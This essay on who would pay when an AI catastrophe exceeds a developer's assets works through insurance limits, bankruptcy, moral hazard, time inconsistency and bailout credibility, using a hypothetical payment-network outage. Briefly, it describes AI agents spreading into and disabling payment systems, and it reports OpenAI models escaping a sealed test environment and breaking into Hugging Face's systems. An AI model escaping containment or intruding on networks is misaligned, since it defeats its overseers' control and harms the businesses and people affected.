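# Implicit government bailouts after an AI catastrophe

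## Who pays when an AI disaster costs more than the developer has

An implicit bailout is a rescue that people expect from a government even though no law or contract requires it. No government has promised to pay for a catastrophe caused by an AI system. But governments have often paid for disasters they never promised to cover, and AI developers and their investors, customers and insurers may expect the same after an AI catastrophe.

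A *backstop* is a government commitment to bear losses above what private parties can or must pay. An *explicit backstop* is set out in law or contract before the loss, with stated terms. An *implicit backstop* is only the shared expectation that government will pay. It costs its holders nothing, and people with free cover may take less care than people who have to pay for it. One remedy is to make the promise explicit and charge for it. In September 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a proposal along these lines, that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large and too widely shared for private insurers. Whether people would take more care under a backstop they pay for than under an implicit one depends on who would bear the loss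 if there were no backstop at all.

### Following a $100 billion loss

In a hypothetical case, a *frontier developer* (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) sells banks and card processors AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. A group of these agents spreads into the networks that settle card and bank payments and disables them. For nine days, shops cannot take cards and wages do not arrive, and some firms run out of cash and fail. The losses come to $100 billion. Creditors could recover at most $40 billion from the developer.

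A small version of this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By CSIS's account, they touched no customer data. The size of the hypothetical loss is an assumption, but a plausible one given the cost of past disasters. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide, the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage at some tens of billions, and the coronavirus pandemic at about $16 trillion for the United States alone.

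The first money would probably come from the victims' own insurers. Typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access and malicious code regardless of who or what the intruder is, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) by the British law firm Stewarts. A bank whose systems the agents entered could therefore claim for repairs and lost income. A shop that lost sales only because it could not take cards would need a policy that covers losses from another company's breakdown, and many shops have none. Even a well-insured bank may argue with its insurer over whether thousands of agent actions count as one event or many, because the answer determines how much the insurer owes and how many deductibles the bank must pay.

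Reinsurers take on part of an insurer's losses for a share of the premiums. They stay solvent by covering largely unrelated risks, such as warehouse fires in one country and car crashes in another. The payment outage is harder to reinsure because it hits everybody in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford one AI provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". An insurer that does pay normally takes over its policyholder's right to sue, so it can try to recover the money from the developer.

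Much of the cost may never reach the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous twelve months, and CSIS found comparable terms at other developers. Under such terms, a bank that paid $20 million in fees and lost $2 billion could recover at most $20 million. Shops and households signed nothing with the developer, so no contract limits their claims, but they need a legal ground for suing. Stewarts thinks proof that an agent went rogue is unlikely to be enough unless the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the attack. Courts in many American states also reject negligence claims for purely financial loss from people who suffered no injury or property damage, and most of the shops lost only money. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* calls liability for frontier AI development unresolved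 in the United States.

Suppose the courts do hold the developer liable for the full $100 billion. This is the assumption most favorable to the idea that lawsuits keep developers careful.

### What insurers will cover

The developer's own liability insurance would cover very little of the loss. The most concrete public figure is from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, or 0.3% of the hypothetical loss. CSIS puts the visible ceiling for frontier developers in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, while a single large company can buy several billions of cover in mature lines such as property. Specialist AI policies are even smaller. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. The reinsurer Munich Re also stops at $50 million,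 according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026. In the same story, the head of Testudo, another AI insurer, says that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that it doesn't exist.

He sells AI insurance and has reason to talk up demand, but the buyers agree with him. In its October 2026 share-sale prospectus, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Companies going public disclose every risk they can identify, so the warning alone proves little. Better evidence comes from a loss that has already occurred. Anthropic's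 insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports from the filing in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. AI companies are considering setting aside investors' money for such claims, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly explored captives, which are insurance companies that a firm sets up and owns to insure itself. A captive's money is the developer's own money, so it adds nothing to what victims can collect unless the captive buys reinsurance. In the invented case, that money would already be counted in the $40 billion.

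Two features of AI risk limit how much cover insurers will offer. One model runs inside thousands of businesses, so an insurer cannot put an upper limit on its losses. Insurers also cannot see how policyholders use AI, so they cannot tell careful customers from reckless ones. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability and found that it failed outright on both of these points. The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 suggests how much loss the industry as a whole would tolerate. Insurers lost $32.5 billion, Trout notes, and then swiftly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it.

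Ordinary business policies are a separate matter from the developers' own cover, and they are in flux. Most of them neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in that category. American insurers have been acquiring the right to end it:

- Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. As Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out, one removes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (defamation, for instance) from general liability policies, one removes only the last of these, and one removes injury and damage from cover for a firm's products and finished work.
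- More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests.
- Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026.

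Insurers can file an exclusion without applying it. AIG says it has no current plans to apply the one it filed, and the Verisk executive who helped write the standard forms told Jergler in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that it would advise clients to leave any insurer that imposed AI exclusions. The standard forms also apply to general liability, whereas the banks in the invented case would claim on cyber policies, where Stewarts found in late 2026 that AI exclusions of the relevant kind were still uncommon. So for now, insurers would pay some of the $100 billion without having charged for the risk. Verisk was drafting a further exclusion for AI agents in July 2026, and a real payment outage would presumably persuade insurers to adopt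 exclusions within one renewal season.

Little has changed since October. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) summarises a November report by Allianz Commercial, a large business insurer. Allianz says it is tracking AI claims worth millions of euros and that such cases could easily cost the whole industry around $100 million. That would not put AI among the top 20 causes of commercial insurance losses, although Allianz thinks the confirmed claims understate the exposure. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell, a cyber insurer, will sell a standalone AI liability policy from January 1, 2027, to small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. Neither development raises the limit for the companies that build the models.

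### The developer's $40 billion

With almost no insurance to draw on, victims turn to the developer's own assets. The $40 billion figure is a simplification that doesn't fit every real company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports from the prospectus that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026. The company could have paid $100 billion that day and kept $31.7 billion. A company in that position would fall short only if losses exceeded roughly $130 billion.

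However, Anthropic also needs that money for cloud computing. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. Its owners' shares are worth far more than its cash, since investors expected the company's value to pass $1 trillion, and a company worth that much could in principle sell new shares to pay its victims. But it would have to sell them at its value after the disaster. If a developer's agents had just stopped the country's payments, customers might be leaving and regulators might want its models switched off, and then nobody would buy the new shares.

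If the developer cannot pay, bankruptcy law divides its remaining assets. Lenders who hold collateral take the collateral first. Accident victims usually hold none, so they are unsecured creditors, along with suppliers and ordinary bondholders, and everyone in that group receives the same fraction of what the company owes them. Shareholders come last. If the company owes victims $100 billion and has $40 billion left for unsecured creditors, victims would collect the full $40 billion if they were the only ones in the group. If computing suppliers also claim $60 billion for broken contracts, total claims rise to $160 billion, each creditor gets 25 cents on the dollar, and the victims collect $25 billion. Long purchase commitments like those Anthropic has signed can therefore reduce what victims receive, even from a company that looks rich.

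Using the simpler figure, the shortfall is $60 billion, which falls on the victims unless someone else covers it. The state automatically bears some of the cost because tax receipts drop, unemployment claims rise, and deposit insurance pays out if a bank fails. Politicians decide whether the state also covers any of the rest.

### What the developer stands to lose

*Limited liability* means that shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. If a company goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot take its owners' houses or other investments. This rule lets people invest in companies they do not run, but it also means that damages beyond what a company can pay do not deter it. A company that cannot pay the damages a court could award is called *judgment-proof*.

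This weakens the developer's incentive to take care. Suppose a safety measure costs the developer $500 million and cuts the chance of the payments disaster this year from 2% to 1%. The disaster would cause a $100 billion loss, so the measure saves society $1 billion on average, twice its cost. But the owners can lose only $40 billion, so it saves them $400 million on average, which is less than it costs, and they are better off leaving it out. If they had $100 billion of assets at stake, they would pay for it.

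In that calculation, bankruptcy alone excuses the owners from the last $60 billion. They lose the same amount whether or not taxpayers later pay that $60 billion to the victims. An expected bailout can make someone less careful only by sparing them a loss they would otherwise bear.

The general name for this effect is *moral hazard*, which means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else will bear part of the loss. Ordinary insurance creates it too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the main ways insurers limit it: making the policyholder pay the first part of each loss, pricing premiums by individual risk, monitoring behaviour, and refusing claims from customers who broke the policy's terms. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover, but the list is standard. A government that people only expect to pay does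 none of these things. *Charity hazard* is the moral hazard that comes from expecting public or charitable help, and it includes buying too little insurance.

Care taken by people other than the developer's owners also matters. Lenders can demand safeguards before they lend, insurers can inspect, and customers can choose a safer supplier or insist on better contract terms. Banks and shops can keep a manual fallback in case the network stops.

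### Forms of rescue

"Bailout" can refer to several different acts, each of which relieves different people. Any of them counts as *ad hoc relief* if the government decides on it after the disaster without having committed to it beforehand.

| Form of rescue | In the $100 billion case, the government… | Who has less reason for care beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency response | restores the networks and supplies cash | Potential victims and customers, who can keep thinner fallbacks; insurers, who face smaller claims |
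| Payments to victims | pays households and firms what nobody else will | Potential victims, who can buy less insurance; customers, who face fewer complaints from their own clients |
| Loans or guarantees to damaged businesses | lends to banks and shops short of cash | Customers and potential victims |
| Rescue of the developer or its creditors | puts in capital, or pays the developer's debts | Lenders; customers who depend on the model; owners, if their shares keep any value |
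| Support for the whole sector | guarantees the debts of every frontier developer | Owners and lenders of all developers |
| Liability cap passed after the event | limits total claims to, say, $10 billion | Owners, lenders and the developer's liability insurers |

The liability cap is a bailout that is easy to overlook because the treasury spends nothing. With a $10 billion cap, the hypothetical developer's owners keep $30 billion that would have gone to victims, who are left with $90 billion of losses. Potential victims who foresee such a cap have reason to take more care, since they will bear more of the damage. Mondaq notes that some people in government and the industry oppose a liability shield because exposure to lawsuits makes developers manage their risks.

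The government is most likely to rescue the developer itself if people consider it *too big to fail*, meaning so important to the economy or the state that they expect the government to prevent its collapse. Even then, the government can treat lenders and owners differently. If it cancels the shares but repays the debts in full, the owners have reason to be more careful in future, but lenders learn that they don't need to look closely at the next developer.

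The government can compensate victims and still make the company that hurt them pay. Suppose it pays the victims $100 billion at once, takes over their claims, and then collects the developer's $40 billion. Taxpayers lose $60 billion and the owners are left with nothing. Recovering public payments afterwards from the responsible firm, its industry or policyholders is called *recoupment*. Now suppose the government pays the same $100 billion but collects nothing from the developer. The victims are as well off as in the first case, but taxpayers lose $100 billion and the owners keep $40 billion. Owners who expect this second outcome have no financial reason to buy the $500 million safety measure, whereas owners who expect the first at least weigh its cost against $400 million.

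Payments to victims can still do harm with recoupment. A bank that expects public money after an outage has less reason to fight a clause that limits its supplier's liability to twelve months of fees. It may also pay more for a risky product than it would if it expected to bear the loss itself. The developer's owners then get some of the benefit through the product's price, years before any disaster and without any rescue of the company.

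### The argument in five premises

The case for replacing the implicit backstop with an explicit, priced one needs all of the following to hold.

1. *Governments would pay.* After a large enough disaster they pay for losses they had no duty to cover, even when they said beforehand that they would not. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency: the policy that is best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the moment comes.
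2. *An AI catastrophe would be such a case.* The past rescues concerned banks, storms, terrorism and the like. Something like the payments outage would have to move governments in the same way, and it matters whether they would rescue the victims, the developer or both.
3. *The expectation weakens care.* Developers, lenders, customers, insurers or potential victims must actually behave differently because they expect help, over and above the carelessness that limited liability already produces.
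4. *Charging for an explicit promise would restore care.* The charge would have to rise and fall with the risk each developer creates. A flat fee raises money and leaves the $500 million safety measure as unattractive as it was.
5. *The explicit promise would replace the unpriced one.* People would have to believe that government will pay what the scheme promises and no more. If they expect a further rescue once the scheme's limit is reached, developers hold a paid guarantee with a free one on top.

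Any of the premises could be false on its own, and the consequences depend on which one is. If the third is false, the unspoken expectation of a bailout does little damage, and a formal guarantee could create the moral hazard it was meant to remove. If only the fifth is false, charging developers may still make them more careful about losses below the scheme's limit, while leaving the largest disasters, which prompted the scheme, as underpriced as they are today.

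## Why governments struggle to keep a promise not to pay

A government worried about moral hazard could announce that it will never pay for an AI disaster. If developers, banks and insurers believed it, there would be no implicit backstop to replace. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) thinks they would be wrong to believe it, because governments cannot credibly commit to refusing a bailout to a critical industry or relief to disaster victims. He gives this point only one sentence, but economists have worked out the reasoning in other settings. A small game with invented numbers shows how that reasoning works and where it could fail.

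### A promise in two stages

Take the payments outage again. The developer pays its $40 billion, and suppose the remaining $60 billion all falls on the banks. The banks have about $60 billion of capital between them, so a loss of that size would ruin them. They could prepare by building a manual fallback, which would cost them $600 million a year and cut their own loss in an outage from $60 billion to $10 billion, an amount they could absorb. The chance of an outage is 2% a year. Events run in this order:

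1. The government announces that it will not pay.
2. The banks decide whether to build the fallback.
3. The outage happens, or it doesn't.
4. If it happens, the government decides again whether to pay.

If the government lets ruined banks close at step 4, their depositors, borrowers and employees suffer another $30 billion of damage. If it pays the $60 billion, the banks survive. The payment only moves a loss from banks to taxpayers, but the higher taxes needed to fund it do some harm by discouraging work and investment. If that harm is 20 cents per dollar raised, it comes to $12 billion for the full rescue. The table leaves out the developer's $40 billion, and its yearly averages include the cost of the fallback.

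| Banks | Government after an outage | Total loss in an outage | Average yearly cost to the banks | Average yearly cost to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build the fallback | Refuses | $10 billion | $0.80 billion | $0.80 billion |
| Build the fallback | Pays | $12 billion | $0.60 billion | $0.84 billion |
| Don't build it | Refuses | $90 billion | $1.20 billion | $1.80 billion |
| Don't build it | Pays | $72 billion | $0 | $1.44 billion |

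Economists solve a game like this from the last step backwards. If the banks have not built the fallback, paying holds the total loss to $72 billion and refusing lets it reach $90 billion, so the government pays. If they have built it, refusing is cheaper, so the government refuses. The banks can work this out at step 2. Preparing would cost them $800 million a year on average and not preparing would cost them nothing, so they don't prepare, and society bears $1.44 billion a year instead of $800 million. If the banks had believed the announcement, they would have expected not preparing to cost them $1.2 billion a year, and they would have built the fallback.

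The announcement fails because it doesn't change the choice the government faces at step 4. The government pays whenever *D*, the damage to bystanders if it refuses, is larger than *kL*, where *L* is the loss it would take over and *k* is the harm from raising each dollar. Here *D* is $30 billion and *kL* is $12 billion, so the government pays. To make a refusal believable, someone has to change *D* or *kL*, or take the choice away from the government.

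This game concerns how much care the banks take. The same reasoning applies to the developer's owners and lenders only if the government would rescue them too.

### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave this problem of time inconsistency its general form. One of its examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best course is to protect the houses with expensive dams and levees. People would not build there if they knew that no levees would follow. But each buyer knows that the government will protect the houses if he and others build, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* retells the story with cash relief for flood victims. Because the public has seen officials help flood victims before,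 it may not believe a promise that there will be no help this time.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that officials will choose in the same way later. The government that pays at step 4 is following a consistent policy. To see what it leaves out, let *x₁* be the care people take at the start, *x₂* what they do later, *π₂* the government's later policy and *S* the welfare of society. An official who chooses *π₂* after the disaster treats *x₁* as fixed. An official who could choose *π₂* at the start and stick to it would also count this term:

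(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how much the policy people expect changes how careful they are. The second is how much that care is worth to society, including its effect on what people do later. If either factor is zero, an official who decides late chooses the same policy as one who decides early. Time inconsistency therefore does harm only if the argument's third premise, that expecting a rescue makes people less careful, also holds.

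In Kydland and Prescott's model, officials weigh the whole future correctly and still go wrong, so the problem does not depend on short-sighted politicians. It arises because nothing makes an official deciding in ten years' time count how the expectation of his decision affects choices made today. The problem does not depend on greed or on conflict between groups either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households.

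Their flood-plain example also includes a remedy that does not depend on a promise, which is a law against building there. This law acts at step 2. In the bank game, a regulator could order the banks to build the fallback, and the government would then have no reason to rescue them after an outage. But the regulator would have to know which precautions are worth ordering, which is harder for a new technology than for a flood plain.

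### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, reprinted in the *Independent Review* in 2025, examines a similar problem from the helper's side. As ProMarket retells it, a Samaritan gives money to a man who takes it and does not work. She wants him to work, and he eventually would if she stopped giving, but first she would have to watch him starve. Buchanan thought that refusing takes "strategic courage" and that modern people, who weigh gains and losses over the short term, have become too soft for it.

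Buchanan distinguished an active and a passive version of the Samaritan's dilemma. In the active version, the Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does. In the passive version, she prefers to help only if the recipient doesn't work. The government in the bank game is a passive Samaritan. It pays only banks that did not prepare, and the banks exploit this by not preparing.

Lagerlöf (2002), in *Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma*, describes the effect on the recipient as an implicit tax. If saving an extra dollar reduces the help you will receive by ten cents, the tax on saving is 10 percent. In his basic model, a recipient whose helper cares enough saves nothing and lives on the transfer. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* shows, in a formal version of Buchanan's game, that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely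 to show the courage to refuse help that Buchanan asked for.

Time inconsistency and the Samaritan's dilemma often occur together, but they have different causes. Kydland and Prescott's official pays without feeling pity, because once the houses are built or the banks are ruined, paying leaves society better off. The harm to everyone comes from people expecting him to pay. Buchanan's Samaritan pays because refusing hurts her, and she would face this problem even if the recipient's misery affected nobody else.

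After the payments outage, a government would have two reasons to pay. It would save the banks mostly because their collapse would damage other people, so it could let the banks fail if it had another way to prevent that damage. The economy does not depend on a shopkeeper who lost her savings in the outage, but officials would help her because they and their voters cannot stand to leave her with nothing. Improving the banking system would not change that. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, report that Buchanan recommended institutions that keep helpers from becoming personally involved, alongside an ethic of individual responsibility. A disaster agency that pays fixed amounts under fixed rules would be one such institution, as long as politicians don't raise the amounts when victims appear on television.

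### Taking the same risk as everyone else

Each bank decides for itself, although the discussion so far has treated the banks as a single actor. A government that would rescue ten ruined banks might let a single bank fail. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) shows that this difference pushes banks to take risks together.

Banks in the model can either borrow heavily for short periods, which lets them invest more, or hold cash in case of a crisis. In a crisis, the central bank can help banks that are short of cash by cutting interest rates. But a rate cut also affects the rest of the economy and leads some firms to invest in projects that are not worth their cost. That harm is about the same however many banks the cut saves, so the central bank accepts it only if enough banks are in trouble.

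The same thing happens in the bank game with one change. Suppose there are ten equal banks, and a rescue does $12 billion of harm however many of them it saves. Each ruined bank would cause $3 billion of damage to bystanders. The government therefore rescues the banks if five or more are ruined and refuses if there are three or fewer (at four it is indifferent). Now consider one bank's choice:

- If most other banks build the fallback, a bank that skips it will be ruined alone and get no help. Skipping costs it $120 million a year on average and building costs $80 million, so it builds.
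- If at least four other banks skip the fallback, a bank that joins them will be part of a rescue. Skipping now costs it nothing, so it skips.

Both outcomes are self-sustaining. If every other bank is careful, a careless bank bears its own losses. If most are careless, a careful bank spends $60 million a year on protection that its rivals get free. As Farhi and Tirole put it, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles". In *collective moral hazard*, each firm's risk-taking encourages the others to take risks, because a rescue is more likely when they are in trouble together. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example shows this to a lesser degree, since the buyer expects a levee only if others build houses too.

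In Farhi and Tirole's model, breaking large banks into small ones does nothing, because twenty half-sized banks with the same exposure cause as much damage when they fail together as ten full-sized ones. Banks that can choose their risks choose the ones other banks have taken, which is the opposite of the usual advice to look for investments that do well when the rest of the market does badly. In the model, the regulator's job is to limit the exposure of the whole group and, if regulation is costly, to concentrate on the firms that officials would be most tempted to save.

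Ten banks that all buy agents from the same developer share an exposure of this kind, even if each picked the developer for its quality. But the model's result depends on a rescue having a large fixed cost. A cut in interest rates fits that assumption well. A payment to one named victim has a much smaller fixed cost, so a government could afford it even when few others were hurt. Farhi and Tirole also allow direct payments in an extended version of the model. The results still hold there, because officials cannot tell which banks need money and waste some of it on banks that don't.

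### Providing insurance before the loss

If the government will help anyway, it may do better to help earlier. *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (Coate, 1995) studies a society where the rich care about the poor, and the poor might suffer a loss. If the government gives the poor money, they may go without insurance and rely on charity if the loss comes. Coate proposes that the government give them insurance instead.

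Suppose a shop has a 2% chance each year of losing $50,000, and insurance against that loss costs $1,000 a year. If the government gives the owner $1,000 in cash, she can spend it on something else and count on $50,000 of charity after a disaster, which costs her helpers another $1,000 a year on average. If the government gives her the insurance instead, it covers the loss and nobody has to decide whether to rescue her. Lagerlöf lists several economists who use similar reasoning to defend compulsory social insurance.

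Coate's solution deals with people who buy too little insurance, but it does not make anyone take more care to avoid causing the loss or to prevent it. If the ten banks were given free insurance, the fallback would be as unattractive as it is when they expect a rescue.

The historian David Moss, in *When All Else Fails*, describes insuring against risk as one of the main things American governments have always done. His examples include limited liability, bankruptcy law, deposit insurance, workers' compensation and disaster relief. Governments take on such risks because, unlike private insurers, they can force everyone to join, which keeps low-risk people in the pool, and can tax and borrow to spread a loss over a whole population and several decades. Trout relies on Moss for the claim that government has historically been the answer to uninsurable risks.

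Moss sees the danger in guarantees that government gives without admitting it. After the 2008 financial crisis, he argued that the rescues had left the largest financial firms with an implicit guarantee, and that government should identify such firms in advance, supervise them more strictly and make them pay for insurance. A treasury that denies having a guarantee has no reason to measure it and no grounds to charge or inspect the firms that benefit. This supports an explicit backstop only if the implicit guarantee exists. If government could refuse to pay, and firms knew it, refusing would be the better policy.

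### Making refusal credible

Governments have tried several ways to make a refusal to pay believable, most of them designed for banks. In the bank game, each has to outweigh the $18 billion that the government saves by paying at step 4.

**Public pledges.** A minister who has publicly promised "no bailouts" and then signs one looks weak or dishonest, and she will refuse to sign if that political damage matters more to her than the $18 billion. The damage is small, though, when voters want the rescue, and there may be none if a different minister made the promise. Officials can also say that nobody could have foreseen this particular disaster, which would sound convincing after an AI catastrophe.

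**Deliberate ambiguity.** Officials may decline to say what they would do, which central bankers call constructive ambiguity. If the banks put the chance of a rescue at *p*, skipping the fallback costs them an average of (1 − *p*) × $1.2 billion a year, so they will build it, at a cost of $800 million, as long as *p* is below one third. The government never has to make a promise it would break. But it still prefers to pay every time it reaches step 4, so the banks have reason to be unsure only if they don't know how officials weigh the damage, and they learn more about that from each rescue. Uncertainty also affects firms unequally, because a giant bank can be much more confident of help than a small one. In a panic, silence can make matters worse, since depositors who don't know whether they are safe will withdraw their money.

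**Legal bans on rescue lending.** A ban removes an option at step 4, or at least makes it slower and riskier for officials to use. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress barred the Federal Reserve from emergency lending to save a single failing company. Its emergency programs must now be open to a broad group of firms, and the Treasury secretary must approve them. Officials can still design a program for a whole industry, and the legislature that passed a ban can repeal it in the week of the disaster, when its members face the step 4 choice themselves. Lawyers can also interpret a ban's wording narrowly. European Union treaties bar member states from taking on each other's debts, but in 2010 euro-area governments lent money to Greece on the view that a loan didn't count as taking on its debts. A ban that holds also has a drawback, because it prevents lending to a sound bank that has run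 short of cash in a panic.

**Resolution plans** reduce the damage from refusing to pay. Under a typical plan, an authority takes over the failing bank, moves deposits and payments into a temporary company, and leaves the shareholders and some creditors with what remains. If that reduced the damage to bystanders from $30 billion to $8 billion, the government would prefer to refuse, and the banks would know this without any promise. But officials may not trust the plan when a bank actually fails. Swiss authorities had one for Credit Suisse in 2023 and instead chose a state-supported takeover by its rival UBS. A plan for one bank's failure may also not work if ten fail at once. If an AI developer failed, an administrator would have to keep running models that few outsiders understand and that may have just caused the disaster.

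Regulators can require a bank to issue debt that turns into shares when the bank fails. The lenders then supply the new capital instead of taxpayers, and because they expect this, they have reason to watch the bank's risks beforehand. But if the lenders are other banks, pension funds or ordinary savers, officials will want to prevent their losses too. The problem is worse with an AI developer, because the victims of its accidents are also unsecured creditors. Rules that impose losses on creditors would have to put victims ahead of lenders, or they would take money from the people the government most wants to help.

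Unlike the other measures, resolution plans and rules that impose losses on creditors make refusing a bailout the better choice after the disaster as well as before it, so they still work when a new government takes office. But they take years to prepare, and regulators have built them mainly for banks and other financial firms.

### When governments can refuse

In the bank game, the government chooses only once. Real governments face many failures, and a rescue today affects what firms expect tomorrow. Farhi and Tirole compare their results with a model by Chari and Kehoe in which a single bailout destroys the government's reputation and worsens outcomes from then on, which gives officials a reason to refuse. In the bank example, whether that reason is strong enough depends on how heavily the government discounts the future. Suppose that one rescue convinces banks that every later government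 will pay, and one refusal convinces them that none will. Refusing costs society $18 billion now and saves it $640 million a year afterwards, the difference between $1.44 billion and $0.80 billion. At a discount rate of 3% a year, those savings are worth about $21 billion today, so the government should refuse. At 5% they are worth about $13 billion, so it should pay. The break-even rate is roughly 3.6%.

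A finance minister who expects to leave office in two years will see $1.3 billion of those savings. A disaster with a 2% yearly chance happens about once in fifty years, so hardly anyone who saw the government refuse a bailout after the last one will still be running a bank when the next one happens. Reputation works better for small, frequent failures, because a government that lets a small bank close every few months can build up a record. But a giant bank can learn very little from that record about its own chances of a bailout.

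Governments do keep some promises they would gain by breaking, such as patents, which are Kydland and Prescott's other example. Once an invention exists, society would do best to let everyone copy it, but few people take that policy seriously, because it would discourage future inventions. Patent holders can sue when the state ignores their rights, and they have the money to do it. By contrast, breaking a no-bailout promise leaves each taxpayer only slightly poorer, so no one in particular has a strong reason to go to court.

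Voters could punish a government that breaks its promise. Anger at the bank rescues of 2008 helped produce the 2010 lending restrictions, but by then the money had gone out. Voters are also less hostile to help for ordinary people. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. So fear of voters might stop a government from paying a developer's shareholders but would push it to compensate households.

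Farhi and Tirole's model gives a more hopeful reason to think refusal is possible. If banks expect the central bank to be tough, they hold enough cash, the crisis does little damage, and the central bank has no reason to rescue them. The government in the ten-bank example would give in if it faced ten ruined banks, but it won't face them if each bank expects the others to prepare. Banks need to start out with that expectation, and after years of rescues they probably expect the opposite. A rule requiring most of them to build the fallback would change that.

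Officials' ignorance can also help. In one of Lagerlöf's examples, the helper does not know whether the recipient is rich or poor, and gives a large sum only to someone she believes is poor. A poor man who squanders his money may be mistaken for a rich man who did the same and get little, so he may save instead. If the helper thinks the recipient is probably poor, other outcomes are possible, including one in which both rich and poor recipients squander their money and receive the large sum. That case is closer to a catastrophe, where officials can see that most people need help.

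Governments can refuse a bailout most easily when a failure hurts few bystanders. Companies go bankrupt every week without a government rescue, even though no special law forbids one. In the bank game, the government refuses once the damage from refusing falls below $12 billion. Farhi and Tirole likewise find no commitment problem if officials give little weight to the people who depend on the banks. An AI developer whose customers could switch to a rival within days might also fail without a rescue, and its owners would lose everything, but the shops and households it had harmed would still be asking the government for money.

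## What governments paid after disasters they had not promised to cover

The bank game shows why a government might pay after a disaster, but not how often real governments do. Past disasters are the best evidence on that, but counting bailouts requires a stricter definition than money changing hands. In *The financial crisis bailouts*, the MIT finance economist Deborah Lucas (2019) counts something as a bailout when financial distress, or a law passed in response to it, triggers a transfer of value from the government. Help does not count if the recipient paid a fair premium beforehand, or if the government has a credible way to recover the full cost from the industry afterwards. Whether a loan is a bailout therefore depends on whether the government underpriced it, not on whether the borrower repays it in full.

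### A guarantee that officials denied

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders, package many of them into securities, and guarantee the payments on those securities. Congress chartered both firms, but private shareholders owned them. The firms told buyers of their debt in writing that the federal government did not guarantee it. Weiss and Seitzinger told Congress in February 2008, in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, that investors assumed the government would rescue the firms anyway and lent to them at close to the government's own interest rate.

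Officials had tried to make the denial more convincing. From 2004 the president stopped appointing the five directors he was entitled to name to each firm's board, and in 2006 the Federal Reserve stopped letting the firms overdraw their accounts with it during the day. But it was hard to believe that any government would let so much debt default. At the end of 2005 the firms had $1.51 trillion of liabilities, and investors held another $2.5 trillion of mortgage securities. The federal government's own debt to the public was $4.6 trillion.

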